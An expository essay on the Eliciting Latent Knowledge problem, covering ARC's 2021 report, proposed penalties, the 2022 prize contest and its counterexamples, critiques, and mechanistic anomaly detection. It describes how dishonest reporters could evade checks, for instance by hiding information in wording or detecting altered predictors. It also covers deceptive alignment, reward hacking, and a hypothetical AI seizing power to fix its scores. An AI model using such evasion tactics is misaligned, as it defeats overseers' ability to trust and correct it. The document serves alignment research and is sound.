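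Paying for a stronger reporter is a good answer if it costs five or even 20 times as much as the predictor and the developers can wait. It may not be if that ratio rises as models improve. Suppose a predictor that costs one unit to train needs 20 units of science, and the cost of the science grows with the square of the predictor's cost. A predictor that costs 10 units would then need 2,000 units of science, raising the ratio from 20 to 200.

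One of the ELK report's co-authors gave a similar answer to a reader who asked for a solution that worked but needed a lot of computation. The co-author agreed that AI-assisted science seems to work with enough computation, but said that in the worst case most realistic slowdowns can become arbitrarily large, so a very slow solution would probably be about as hard to find as a fast one. People might also never discover some of the facts that gradient descent finds, and then the problem would remain open however much computation was used.

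Using debate to choose actions avoids the gap in a different way, because the system would act only on arguments that a judge had accepted. It could not use any knowledge that the debaters were unable to justify, so it would plan less well. Developers would face a similar choice if they made the parts of a neural network communicate in ordinary language. They could train each part to follow a procedure that people understand, which would be fairly safe but would limit the system much as debate would. Or they could let training select whatever messages gave the best results. The messages would still be in English, but people would not know why they worked, and the words might not mean what they seemed to.

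It might also be enough to use gradient descent only for narrow subjects, such as how transistors behave, and leave people's broader picture of the world intact. Christiano and colleagues mention this possibility but set it aside because they want a method that would remove the temptation to take risks even if broad, incomprehensible models proved extremely useful.

Developers who accepted higher costs would still have to make debate and amplification work, which includes finding a way to deal with long arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Christiano and colleagues had assumed that both methods work only for the sake of argument. So the argument about data does not show whether developers could build a safe but expensive system.

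If someone handed Christiano and colleagues a powerful AI system with little time to prepare, they would still push debate, amplification and recursive reward modeling as far as they could to improve people's understanding. They would also collect labels from different people, who might make different mistakes, and include deliberately tricky examples. They thought this might have a good chance of catching many dishonest reporters, but would almost certainly fail for models large enough to do learned optimization.

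## Penalties meant to make honest reporting the easier solution

If the honest reporter and the human simulator both answer every question correctly, they get the same training score. Developers then need some other reason for training to produce the honest one, such as that it is simpler or runs faster.

### What answers alone can settle

Friedl and colleagues turned this observation into their impossibility theorem using causal influence diagrams. These diagrams have an arrow from each quantity to the quantities it directly affects, and they distinguish facts about the world from an AI system's decisions and from the score the system gets in training. In their main example, an AI system reads a report of the temperature, rainfall and wind speed and answers questions about the weather. The report leaves out sunshine, but sunshine affects the measurements, so the system may be able to guess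 whether the sun was shining. The diagram has no arrow from sunshine to the score, because the developers did not observe the sunshine either and cannot check an answer against it.

An answer is truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the system considers most likely. A football referee who relies on linesmen with 99% accuracy will occasionally make an honest call that is wrong. Friedl and colleagues assume that people and the AI system describe the world with the same variables, which excludes ontology mismatches, and that the system is never mistaken about what it observes. They are interested in systems that keep giving the best-scoring answers when conditions change. If a wind gauge jams at zero and the score depends on another station's readings, such a system will stop repeating "no wind" and estimate the wind from the other measurements.

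If a system is capable enough and observes enough to determine the answer, its best guess will always be right, so its honest answers will also be the true ones. It therefore seems promising to train honesty by rewarding true answers. The difficulty is that the reward comes from an evaluator who may be wrong. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty, and the AI system learns from the labels. The system might end up pursuing either of two goals:

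goal A: 1 point if the answer is the most likely truth, otherwise 0

goal B: 1 point if the answer matches the engineer's verdict, otherwise 0

If the engineer makes mistakes in training that the system can learn to predict, every system with the best possible score will copy them, so none of them will be honest. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the same answers get the best possible score under both goals, so a system that pursues goal B will look as good as an honest one until it is given code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to notice.

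The theorem covers training methods that are "indifferent" between all the systems that do as well as possible in training, meaning that, for all the developers know, the method might produce any of them. The conclusion follows quickly, because the system that predicts the engineer is one of them. The theorem is useful mainly because it shows that a successful method must favour honest systems for some reason other than their scores, and that the developers must have grounds to believe that it does. Gradient descent may already favour honesty, but developers who don't know this cannot be certain of the result. Friedl and colleagues also suggest giving feedback based on what happens inside the system.

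Economists can get honest reports from people with private information. In a sealed-bid auction where the winner pays the second-highest bid, for example, the best strategy is to bid what the object is worth to you. Friedl and colleagues point out that this works because the auctioneer actually hands over the object. An AI system would have to stay honest in use, when nobody is rewarding its answers.

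### Making honesty pay for itself

In May 2021 Christiano proposed a way to cancel the instrumental policy's advantage over the honest policy. In his made-up figures, the instrumental policy needed 1,000 extra bits and the honest policy 10,000. He thought much of the difference was duplication, because the honest policy needs rules that connect facts with words, and a system that can predict people already knows how people use words. If training learned the rules first and used them to work out part of the model of people, the bits saved on that model might offset the bits needed for the rules.

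The calculation has two stages:

1. Training fixes half of the system's trillion bits of knowledge about the world, leaving out how people answer questions. It also fixes two ways of answering, the honest policy and the instrumental one. This takes 500 billion bits plus 11,000.
2. Training fills in the other half, including the people, but considers only versions in which the two policies agree on every training question. Only about one in 2 to the power of 10,000 possible versions of people would use words correctly, so the requirement saves 10,000 bits. This stage takes 500 billion bits minus 10,000.

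The total is a trillion bits plus 1,000, the same as for the instrumental policy alone, so honesty has no advantage yet. To give it one, Christiano wanted to add some questions that people at first answer wrongly, with corrections from a more careful process that uses AI assistants.

Hubinger worked on the proposal with Christiano and described a series of ways to defeat it in *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers*. The main weakness is that other requirements can save bits too. For example, a dishonest system could require its model of the world to predict one part of each training example from the rest. Only a very accurate model can do this, so the requirement specifies most of the model with almost no bits, probably including how people use language. Requiring the two policies to agree would then save no further bits.

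Hubinger tried to fix this by having the policies agree on all possible questions, so that the requirement would reveal nothing about the training examples. But people can't answer every possible question, so the check has to skip the ones a person could not understand, and it uses the system's own model of people to identify them. The 10,000-bit saving depends on how rare it is for a model of people to pass. A model in which people understand nothing passes easily, because the check skips every question. Such people are also very simple to describe, so passing is no longer rare and the saving disappears. Hubinger called this problem "basically fatal" to the revised version, though he thought a check limited to basic facts about the world might avoid it.

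A system can also save bits in subtler ways. Predicting how people would behave if they lived for a million years would take a lot of information. A system can avoid needing it by assuming that people would always choose not to live that long, and nothing in the training data would contradict this assumption. The savings may also overlap. If some other requirement already accounts for 3,000 of the 10,000 bits, say, then agreement between the policies saves only 7,000, and honest reporting again takes 3,000 more bits than the alternative.

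### When the translation outgrows the human model

The ELK report's human simulator brings its own model of people, so Christiano and colleagues looked for penalties that would work against it too. Developers add the penalty to the loss:

total loss = errors in the answers + λ × penalty

The number λ determines how much the penalty counts. If both reporters answer every training question correctly, training favors the one with the smaller penalty.

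A penalty on complexity seems to favour honesty. The human simulator needs a complete model of how people think the world works before it can answer any question, while the direct translator only needs to match each human concept to what it corresponds to in the predictor. Developers could increase the translator's advantage by training a separate reporter for each kind of question, since each translator would then need only a few concepts.

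The breaker responds by making the predictor larger. The human model stays the same, but there is no obvious limit to how complicated the translation can become. In the Game of Life example, the direct translator has to store the exact pattern of squares that makes up each object. Suppose there are five kinds of object, that an irregular pattern takes one bit per square to store, and that the human model takes 5,000 bits. All these figures are invented:

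| Squares in each object | Translator for all five objects | Translator for one object | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 500 bits | 100 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 1,000 | 5,000 bits | 1,000 bits | 5,000 bits |
| 10,000 | 50,000 bits | 10,000 bits | 5,000 bits |

The penalty selects the direct translator when objects are small, but it selects the human simulator when objects have 10,000 squares, even if the translator has to recognise only one kind of object. In the ELK report's version, the human model also grows, but more slowly than the patterns.

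Something similar might happen if a predictor described a room in terms of molecules, then atoms, then fields, while humans kept asking how many people were in it. Physics has a limited number of such layers, however. Christiano and colleagues thought that translating existing neural networks might already be complicated.

*Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life*, a write-up of a week's work with Christiano in mid-2021, describes a case where honest reporting starts out as the harder solution. The AI system has to learn the human model whichever way it answers, because the questions use human terms. Simulating people then takes very little extra, whereas translating directly would take a whole new set of rules. A system that simulated people would make mistakes about "soup", the write-up's name for regions that keep changing unpredictably. If the number of live squares in a patch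 of soup stayed constant, the system would report a stable object.

### Faster answers and earlier information

Penalising computation time may work better. To answer even one question, the human simulator has to work out what a person would conclude from the whole video. The direct translator may be able to look up the answer, because the predictor has already done its own reasoning.

But in a very large predictor, looking things up takes time too. If the predictor tracks 10 trillion facts and the translator has to check one in every 100,000, the translator needs 100 million steps, and a human simulator that needed only a million would be faster. Harder training questions would slow the simulator down, but they help only if the translator can still answer them. Christiano and colleagues could not rule out that someone might find questions hard for the simulator but easy for the translator,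 and they considered this much more hopeful than a penalty on complexity.

The two reporters also need different information, and the honest reporter's is available earlier. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and leaves a fake screen in front of the camera, and the screen rips an hour later. If the predictor works through events in order, the information the honest reporter needs is available as soon as the theft happens. The human simulator also needs the rest of the video, because the rip will change what people believe. Developers could therefore penalise a reporter for all the predictor's calculations that it relies on, in addition to its own.

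In the breaker's example, a thief tampers with the camera in a way that nobody could ever notice, then takes the diamond only if the tampering worked. Right after the tampering, the diamond may or may not disappear, but people are already certain to believe it is safe. A reporter can save time by stopping as soon as it can establish either that the diamond will be safe or that people will think so. Here it will answer "safe" before the theft has happened. If this shortcut ever saves time in training, the penalty will favour this reporter over an honest one.

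### Comparing predictors and comparing cases

The direct translator works with only one particular predictor. To find out whether the diamond is there, it might check whether the 38th and 187th facts in the predictor's net are equal. In a different predictor, those two facts would mean something else and the answer would be gibberish. The human simulator reads only the video and the actions, so it works with any predictor that stores them in the same way. Developers could therefore penalise reporters that work with many predictors.

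A dishonest reporter can get around this by memorising what its own predictor looks like. Before answering, it quickly checks the predictor it has been given and gives nonsense answers if anything is different. Memorising the predictor takes extra bits, but not many if the predictor is simple to describe. The three rules of the Game of Life might take 100 bits. That would bring the human simulator in the table to 5,100 bits, while the translator needs 50,000. The same three rules can govern an enormous grid, so this example also defeats the penalties on complexity and computation time.

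However, a predictor has to model the initial conditions as well as the rules that govern how they change. In the real world, those conditions include the people in the room, and a predictor's model of human psychology can't be simple. Christiano and colleagues doubted that this would make the penalty work, but they considered the question open.

Developers could also look for odd patterns in a reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose an innocent-looking action X makes tampering much more likely, for technical reasons that people don't know. After X, the predictor gives a 49% chance of tampering and a 1% chance that the vault stops the thief. People think each has a 1% chance. In about half of these cases, the diamond still appears on the video. The human simulator has to explain this with two events that people consider equally likely, so it attributes about half of these videos to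 each:

| After action X | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of tampering | 49% | 25% |
| Chance that the vault stops the thief | 1% | 25% |
| Chance of both, if the two events are unrelated | 0.5% | 6% |
| Chance of both, according to the reporter | 0.5% | less than 1% |

In the human simulator's answers, tampering and a successful defence almost never happen together, although with a probability of 25% each they should coincide fairly often. Developers could penalise this pattern.

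A dishonest reporter could avoid the penalty only by considering how its answer fits with answers it might give in other cases. Christiano and colleagues compare this to a result about checking proofs. A single liar can work out the most convincing answer using a reasonable amount of memory, but two liars who cannot communicate generally can't keep their stories consistent, even in exponential time, because neither knows what the other has been asked.

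Christiano and colleagues still suspected that there is always some way to cheat. To hide the pattern, the reporter needs to know where people's expectations are wrong, and it might be able to find out by using a model only slightly better than theirs. If that model is twice the size of the human one and the predictor is a trillion times the size of the human one, the reporter can consult the better model many times and still do much less work than the direct translator. They called this argument "very far from watertight" and thought some consistency check might still give honest reporting a large advantage.

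A badly chosen check can also favor a dishonest translation over an honest one. *Answering Questions Honestly in the Game of Life* considers training a translation so that translated states change in the way people expect. A translation that turns every state into an empty grid would pass, because people expect an empty grid to stay empty. An honest translation might fail if the soup contained a machine for making gliders, which are small patterns that move across the grid. It would report that a billion gliders were about to come out of the soup, and people who had seen soup produce only an occasional glider would not believe it.

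### The 2022 prize contest

In January and February 2022, the Alignment Research Center (ARC) offered prizes for new proposals. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000 in total. This covered 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome every counterexample that ARC had listed. ARC then looked for new counterexamples and found at least one for each of the main families of proposals. Most proposals explored ideas that ARC had already considered.

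| How the proposal favours honesty | Counterexample |
|---|---|
| Reward answers that differ between situations that look the same on camera (honourable mentions) | The reporter chooses at random among the situations that fit the footage |
| Penalise a reporter if another model can use its workings to predict people (honourable mentions) | A human simulator scrambles its workings so that no other model can use them |
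| Reward answers that are useful to another AI system | The reporter hides information in details that nobody can check |
| Require similar predictor states to get similar answers | The predictor stores sentences, and adding the word "not" reverses the meaning |
| Limit how much of the predictor the reporter can read | It can take less information to know what people will believe than what is true |
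| Compress the predictor's state, keeping only what the answers require | The compressed version describes what people would believe |
| Use the reporter to change one fact in the predictor, then check whether the consequences make sense | The reporter detects the change and says what people would expect to follow from it |
| Train a reporter for a simple predictor and update it as the predictor improves | The predictor acquires a completely new way of making forecasts |
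| Let the predictor pass some of its work to a model that reasons like a person | The predictor invents a situation that tricks the model into doing unrelated calculations |

The most popular prizewinning idea was to reward answers that help another AI system, for example by helping it guess the predictor's internal state. The direct translator should do well because its answers convey a lot about what the predictor has worked out. But a dishonest reporter could convey even more by encoding extra information in its choice of words. ARC thought a reporter could almost always do this, so it gave only honourable mentions to proposals that were vulnerable to it.

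Better versions allowed only a few possible answers and checked whether they were consistent. To find a counterexample to these, ARC had to assume that the reporter could hide information in facts the checks did not cover, such as what was happening on the dark side of the moon. ARC regarded this as a substantial extra assumption, so the counterexample is weaker than the one about wording. Developers could leave out questions about the moon, but when people can't tell whether someone has tampered with the camera, many relevant facts are just as hard to check.

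The proposal to update the reporter gradually resembles a common view among machine learning researchers, that a system trained to be honest early on will stay honest because each update is small. This works if adapting the direct translator takes 200 bits each time the predictor improves and switching to simulating people takes 5,000, because honesty then takes fewer bits at every step. It can fail if a predictor that used to work in terms of objects also starts to calculate individual squares. The predictor may give these calculations little weight at first, but translating them could take 50,000 bits, so training will add a human simulator for them. The reporter will then be honest about some of what the predictor knows and will say what people would believe about the rest.

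Compression held up comparatively well. The best way to compress the predictor's state is to keep only what people would believe, but the obvious method requires going through every possible world. ARC had to assume that there was a shortcut that took little computation, and acknowledged that compression "really does seem to make a bad reporter's job harder".

Some entrants changed the training data instead. One idea was to train the reporter on the judgments of increasingly careful evaluators, hoping it would extrapolate to the truth. But it might extrapolate only to a somewhat more careful evaluator, who could still miss some kinds of tampering. Another idea was to train in simulated worlds where the developers know all the facts, but nobody knew how to build simulations that were varied and realistic enough. In a separate post listed by the Alignment Research Center, Christiano gave counterexamples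 to several more approaches, including one from John Maxwell, who won a prize in the contest.

ARC evaluated the proposals by argument and did not train any models, so the contest did not show how often the proposals would fail in practice.

### The ideas ARC kept

Christiano and colleagues at first expected the hardest part to be finding any loss that scored the direct translator better than the human simulator. By the time they published the ELK report, several of their techniques seemed able to do this in the simplest cases, and they were no longer sure there was a fundamental obstacle. Christiano put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at about 50%, and the chance of major progress within a year at 25%.

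Christiano and colleagues hoped that penalties on computation time and inconsistency could at least force a dishonest reporter to learn the translation. In the example of the thief who tampers first, the reporter checks for evidence that the diamond is safe and for evidence that people will think it is. If imitative generalization let people learn the translation and the shortcut separately, they could use the translation and discard the shortcut. The researchers thought they had a less than even chance of making the penalties strong enough for this.

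Another idea was to shorten the translation. Diamonds are rare, hard and sparkly, and they come from the earth's mantle. These few facts are enough to identify them. The reporter could store the facts and search the predictor for something that fits, which might take fewer bits than storing a complete definition. But people's beliefs about diamonds fit the same facts, so the search also needs a way to rule out the human simulator.

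If they had little time to prepare, Christiano and colleagues would also train many reporters with different penalties and reject a plan if any of them reported tampering. A human simulator would not report tampering that people couldn't notice, so a single warning is probably worth taking seriously. This works only if training has not rewarded reporters for giving alarming answers or for disagreeing with one another. Some entrants in the prize contest had suggested keeping the reporters that agreed with most of the others, which could eliminate the only honest one.

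Christiano and colleagues were most excited about examining why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. People expect a diamond that is in the room after ten minutes to be there after eleven, and both the direct translator and the human simulator will usually give consistent answers. The direct translator's answers might be consistent because the parts of the predictor that represent the diamond at those two times are strongly connected. The human simulator's answers are consistent because it looks for an account that people would find coherent. If developers could trace these reasons, they could choose a reporter whose consistency came from the predictor. The researchers admitted that the idea was "pretty vague" and that they could not yet say what a reason was, a question that led to ARC's later work on explanations.

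## Does safe oversight depend on knowing what a model knows?

ARC called ELK central to alignment. This could mean that people cannot safely oversee a powerful model without a way to find out what it knows. It could also mean that a solution to ELK, together with amplification and imitative generalization, would go most of the way to training safe systems. Either claim could be true without the other, and a plan in the ELK report for using a solution supports only the second.

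### A plan for a cake-making AI

Christiano and colleagues imagine that the most efficient way to train a very intelligent AI system is to have it bake cakes. People score each cake that the system, Cakey, bakes for taste from 1 to 10. Once Cakey is clever enough, it stages a coup and sets up a surveillance state that forces everyone to give its cakes a 10 forever.

Cakey is the unaligned benchmark in this story. Its developers would like to have the skills and knowledge it picks up along the way, without building a system that cares about cake scores. They would go about it like this:

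1. They search for instructions that would let a person with AI assistants bake cakes as good as Cakey's. This step combines imitative generalization with amplification.
2. The best instructions may tell the person to rely on a model that nobody understands, such as a huge physics simulation. The developers solve ELK for that model, which means finding out how its contents correspond to things people care about, such as whether someone is alive.
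3. The assisted person uses the model and the translation to score predicted futures. Futures in which people are safe and can still decide later what they want get high scores.
4. The developers train a reward model to predict these scores, then train a new AI system to earn high ones.

The plan needs the search because, as Christiano noted in the AXRP (2021) interview, splitting up a question cannot supply facts that someone has to go out and learn, such as the height of the Eiffel Tower. It needs the translation because the best instructions may describe the world in terms, such as atoms, that do not show whether people are happy or only look happy on camera.

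Amplification still has much of its earlier role in the plan. Christiano described a system that starts with some facts, derives new ones by rules, and then takes whichever action it has concluded will get its reward button pressed. He wants to keep the derivation and drop the last step. A person who has seen the facts at one stage can judge the facts at the next, so with AI assistants they can follow the reasoning and use its conclusions for their own purposes. Amplification handles this kind of reasoning, while imitative generalization supplies what the system can only learn from data.

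The plan therefore has amplification's weaknesses, including long arguments whose flaws nobody can find. Christiano and colleagues believed that ELK contained much of the difficulty of the whole plan, but they based this on many of the more obvious hard cases. They called the ideas rough and expected their views to change. Their belief is a reason to work on ELK first, but it is only weak evidence that the other steps would work.

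### Deferring to a future self

The third step seems to require more than ELK can provide. To score the distant future, a person might have to decide whether an alien form of life matters morally, which could require concepts that nobody has yet. The report's version of ELK covers only plain factual questions. Christiano and colleagues avoid this problem with indirect normativity, which means specifying a process for working out what is good instead of specifying what is good.

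Suppose an AI system is deciding whether to lock its owner's door tonight. It predicts two versions of the owner tomorrow, one for each choice. The owner can ask factual questions about both. Have they eaten? Has anyone hurt them? Is the person on camera really them? If one version has missed a meal, the owner will probably prefer the other. The full procedure repeats this comparison many times:

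1. The owner looks at the people in all the futures the system is considering and picks the one they would most like to decide on their behalf. This will usually be a version of themselves from the next day, though they may choose someone wiser.
2. The system predicts whom that person would pick in turn, then whom the next person would pick, and so on.
3. After a great many steps, the system predicts which action the last person in the chain would like best, and takes it.

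Each person has to judge only what happens over about a day, and ordinary facts are usually enough for that. The last person may have spent decades learning and can judge matters that today's owner does not understand.

Small mistakes could add up along the chain. If each day's choice had an independent 1 in 10,000 chance of a serious wrong turn, a chain covering ten years would have about a 31% chance of at least one. Christiano and colleagues reply that people already live with this risk, because what they do today affects who will make their decisions tomorrow. They claim only that AI need not make the process worse, not that it is sure to end well.

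Christiano and colleagues don't think an AI system has to predict in any detail what people will think a century from now, which no system could do. Whatever people eventually decide, they will be unhappy if they have lost all power to act on it. The system can keep them safe, gather money and other resources for them, and wait for them to decide. An unaligned system that seeks power also has to plan for future copies of itself, which will plan for further copies, so an equally capable aligned system should be able to reason similarly. The aligned system's only extra task is to understand what keeps people safe and how they want to change.

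This argument assumes that an AI system can keep people safe and fairly happy without losing much of its ability to compete for resources. It also assumes that people will accept a future in which AI systems mostly wait for them to make up their minds. The first assumption seems shakier because, in a war for example, a system that had to protect a population might lose to one that did not.

It might also be easier for the system to make future people delighted with very little than to earn money for them in a competitive economy. Christiano and colleagues would remove this incentive by having someone from a different possible future judge the result, using the system's factual answers. Making the inhabitants of a future easy to please would then not improve the system's score. But the judge may not want the same things as the people who live in that future, which Christiano and colleagues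 list as a serious complication.

Christiano and colleagues' defence against subtler manipulation is to distrust values that a person reaches in only a few of many similar futures. This can backfire. Suppose people keep their judgment only in air much like today's, and slowly go mad in anything else. If the system considers 100 mixtures of gases and 99 of them drive people mad, the defence would lead it to distrust the values of the people who stayed sane. Christiano and colleagues would therefore add a preference for conditions close to those in which humans have always lived. They regard the danger as one of rapid technological change in general, more than a problem with alignment.

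Christiano told Filan that AI systems working against people made up perhaps half of the risk he saw in handing over intellectual work to AI. Much of the rest came from how AI could disturb the way people decide what they want, for instance by exposing them to arguments far more persuasive than any human could make. A chain of future selves depends on that process staying sound, and honest answers to factual questions would not be enough to protect it.

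### What a solution would leave undone

The system that developers train in the last step could still be dangerous. It might earn high scores only because it expects them to give it a chance to seize power later, a possibility alignment researchers call deceptive alignment. Christiano and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect version of their plan would not rule this out. They hope work on ELK will help, because both problems require training to favor an honest solution over a dishonest one with the same loss.

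In the AXRP interview, Christiano thought it fairly likely that developers would also need more conventional precautions. They could disconnect the system's outputs and look for situations in which it proposes something catastrophic. If those situations are too rare to find, they could alter the system's neurons directly and see what it does. But almost any action is right in some situation, and because the testers would not know what situation the altered neurons represented, they might be unable to tell whether the action was bad.

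Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued in July 2022 that ELK did not address the main problem. He expected a "sharp left turn", in which an AI system's abilities suddenly spread to many new areas while its good behaviour does not. He put his objections to an imaginary version of another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, and warned that he might be misrepresenting the idea. In the proposal he imagined, a reporter alerts developers as soon as a system starts to contemplate deception, and they correct the system with further training.

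Soares doubted that the correction would work, because the new abilities might not come from training, much as human technology took off through culture with little change in human genes. He also doubted that the reporter would keep up with these abilities. Someone who scanned the brains of mammals throughout their evolution might develop tools that read the visual cortex quite well, then find them nearly useless once humans began to think about abstract mathematics. A reporter that did keep up would itself have to be very capable, and developers would need some way to keep it honest through the same sudden change.

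Christiano replied that ARC already considered abilities that could extend far beyond training, such as long chains of logical deduction, or learning by trial and error after release. None had seemed fatal to the approach. He also said that training changes the model in small steps, and that ARC asks how to find a good reporter after each step, given a good one before it. He rejected the idea that the reporter is a second AI system that interprets a fully trained model. He found the sharp left turn too vague to work on and asked for an example of thinking that a reporter could not follow. Another commenter objected that finding a concrete version of the problem might be the hard part.

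Christiano's request was reasonable, since an objection that applies to every proposal gives researchers nothing to fix. But the small steps he described were what ARC hoped to achieve. In its prize contest, ARC had found a counterexample to gradual updating, in which the predictor acquires a completely new way of making forecasts. Soares's second doubt is close to that case, and one can take it seriously without believing in a sudden leap.

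Gabriel Alfour of the AI alignment company Conjecture raised a different difficulty in a written discussion with Christiano in December 2022. AI systems take notes, use tools and work with other systems, so some of their thinking may happen outside any one model. Christiano agreed in principle that even a model with pencil and paper can do kinds of thinking that don't occur within the model alone. Such a system could deliberately take power from everyone without any internal representation of that fact, so a reporter that reads only the model would find no sign of it.

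Christiano answered that overseers judge a model's plans by their consequences, including the effects on any larger system the model builds or joins. If things go wrong later, he wanted to know which judgment had failed. This answers the objection when the model can foresee what the larger system will do, but otherwise even an honest report will not contain a warning.

### Managing without a general solution

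Christiano's discussion with Alfour also shows where ELK fits into ordinary oversight. He described a planner and a supervisor that are parts of the same network and receive the same data. Developers pick some of the planner's decisions at random, and people judge them with the supervisor's help. If the planner plans to consult a calculator, the supervisor can rate this as risky, and if the planner goes ahead, both receive the result.

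This works as long as any action that the planner knows people would reject gets a low score. It can fail if the planner implicitly understands something about a plan that the supervisor does not use when it answers questions. Christiano said that his work focused on these cases. Oversight of this kind clearly depends on eliciting the planner's knowledge, but people who are optimistic about alignment mostly think developers don't need a method that works for every possible planner.

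According to Christiano and colleagues, these optimists hold one of two hopes. Some expect ELK to be easy, even for extremely intelligent systems. They think that training a model on questions people can answer may be enough to make it answer harder ones honestly, or that researchers may find another method that works in practice, such as examining the network's internal mechanisms. They expect that models whose concepts don't match human ones will never really cause trouble.

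Others expect trouble from superintelligent systems but think people can put it off. Developers would train only weaker systems. They would use debate or recursive reward modeling to break tasks into pieces that people understand, and perhaps inspect the systems' internals for signs of deception. These systems would help people reach a more stable situation, for example by solving alignment.

Christiano and colleagues had not met anyone who expected ELK to be a serious problem but was content never to solve it. Leaving it unsolved would mean letting AI systems build a complicated factory in Tanzania without being able to tell whether it was making tiny drones to kill everyone. So optimists of the first kind agree that people must know what their models know, and disagree only about how hard this is. Optimists who rely on weaker systems think people can do without some of this knowledge for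 a while.

In his 2021 question session, Christiano named three main disagreements among alignment researchers that help explain these hopes: whether models will learn to do what their trainers want or only to look good, how alien the models' knowledge will be, and how much time people will have to adapt. Researchers who expect models to learn what their trainers want have good reason to think that honesty will generalize, while those who expect models to use familiar concepts and progress to be gradual have good reason to rely on weaker systems.

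Researchers who prefer experiments tended to be more optimistic about what people can verify and about improvised approaches to alignment. Christiano thought their intuitions were coherent but that nobody had written them up well. By his account, Geoffrey Irving wanted methods that worked well enough in practice. Irving seems to have had a similar outlook, though he may have had other reasons for worrying less.

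Christiano accepted much of the case for practical work. He told Alfour that researchers could almost certainly reproduce reward hacking, in which a system games its score, in the laboratory and measure whether their remedies helped. If deceptive alignment proved a real problem, he thought they had a better than even chance of studying it in the same way. He told Filan that AI might transform the world before it regularly did things that people could not evaluate.

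How soon that happens depends partly on how long people wait before judging. An AI system that has sent a hundred billion emails may know much better than its user which wording will get a friendly reply. If the user waits for the reply, they can judge the email about as well as the system can. After three years, they could ask whether the emails had helped build a lasting friendship. But longer waits give a system more opportunity to manipulate whatever the user looks at. And some decisions cannot wait, such as which of two infrastructure bills a government should pass.

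Christiano and colleagues worried that the time for experiments might be short. Models in 2021 were too weak to show some of the problems clearly, and developers might urgently need a solution soon after models became strong enough to study. They thought theory could help both kinds of optimist even if it never produced a general solution, by showing which failures experimenters should look for and when it is unsafe to train an AI helper purely on results.

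Oversight might also fail because people don't fix problems they could understand. When someone in the question session asked Christiano how AI would most likely cause human extinction, he said he expected people to fix the obvious problems and leave others that were still fairly obvious, but not obvious enough for institutions to respond well. In that case, critics could explain well what was going wrong, and better access to the models' knowledge would help only if somebody acted on it.

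### Designing AI systems, or accepting weaker ones

Some critics agreed that the problem was real but drew a different conclusion from it. Alex Flint's *Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* (2020) describes a hypothetical world that has machine learning but no Newtonian mechanics. Someone trains a model on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and it predicts the planets' movements very well, but nobody can read the law of gravity from its parameters.

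Flint blamed the way machine learning produces models, by searching through a huge number of candidates and keeping whichever scores best. He compared it to a chopstick factory where one department makes sticks of every shape and another only grades them. Engineers, by contrast, design aeroplanes and microwave ovens, and can explain why the designs should work. Flint thought that Christiano had made a strong general case against relying on search, and that researchers should put more effort into designing AI systems that people understand.

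Christiano replied that in AI, design was losing badly to search. He thought the gap might narrow once AI systems could do the designing, and he would switch to working on design if safe search looked hopeless enough. Until then he preferred to prepare for the worst case, since even if most systems were designed, there would probably be some dangerous search.

A commenter studying a hand-written learning algorithm made a more damaging point. People might understand every part of such a system when it starts, but once it has read a book, it contains knowledge that nobody put there. The commenter found the problem of inaccessible information just as hard in this setting. Flint accepted that a designed system would probably still search for explanations and plans of its own. Design might therefore make the learning procedure easier to understand without making it much easier to find out what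 the system has learned.

Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning for AI alignment, doubted that a competitive solution exists. A system built to make paperclips can use all its knowledge to find the action that makes the most of them. A system trained by amplification has to work out what a person would conclude after a lot of thought, which makes it perform somewhat worse. Christiano hoped to avoid this loss by giving people access to the system's knowledge. Kosoy thought it likely that there is an inherent tradeoff between safety and performance, so that any method of getting at the knowledge would either reduce performance in a new way or create a new way for things to go wrong.

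Kosoy offered this judgment without a proof, and it would not defeat ARC's plan if safety reduced performance only slightly. In case the reduction was large, Kosoy hoped for a period in which people use aligned superhuman systems and nobody releases a dangerous one, long enough to build defences against dangerous systems that come later. Developers would have to hold back during that period even though unsafe systems performed better. In the discussion that Conjecture published, Christiano guessed that worry about AI would delay development by three to six months if the risks looked significant but subtle, and by one to two years in a typical scenario that ends in disaster.

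## ARC's research after 2021: from training methods to explanations

When the ELK report appeared in December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022. They hoped either to get closer to a solution or to understand better why the problem was hard. Christiano gave odds of about 50% for a solution that works in the worst case and 25% for major progress within a year.

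Nobody has found such a solution. By November 2022 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had picked one of the several approaches in its report and written a paper on the concept behind it, but still had no adequate definition of that concept. It had not come much closer to a solution or shown why the problem is hard. Other researchers, Friedl and colleagues, explained part of the difficulty with an impossibility theorem in 2026, but the theorem covers only methods that evaluate a model by its behaviour. Christiano's 25% holds up reasonably well, since he thought major progress within a year unlikely, but ARC's optimism about 2022 does not. The 50% had no deadline, but it looks high after five years without a solution.

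ARC chose to examine why a reporter's answers are consistent with one another. Until then, it had mostly proposed ways to train a model and asked what each would produce. Now it started with a trained predictor and asked why the predictor's calculations lead to its predictions.

### Recognising the normal reason

In November 2022 Christiano described joint work with Mark Xu in the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. Applied to the SmartVault, the plan goes like this:

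1. The developers collect cases in which the camera shows the diamond and the diamond really is there. The predictor forecasts a diamond on camera in these cases.
2. They find an explanation of why the predictor's parameters, run on inputs like these, produce such a specific forecast. Millions of pixels have to form a diamond that looks right from several angles and stays the same over time.
3. The planner suggests new actions, and the predictor again forecasts a diamond on camera.
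4. The developers test whether the same explanation accounts for the new forecast. If it doesn't, they treat the plan as possible tampering.

Suppose the explanation for an unchanging picture of a diamond is that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. A thief then swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture stays the same only because the thief studied the diamond and made the fake reflect light in the same way. The arrangement of atoms was not stable, so the explanation fails. It would fail even if the fake matched the diamond atom for atom. Atoms in a diamond normally stay in place because small disturbances can't dislodge them, but here someone engineered an enormous disturbance to leave the same arrangement behind.

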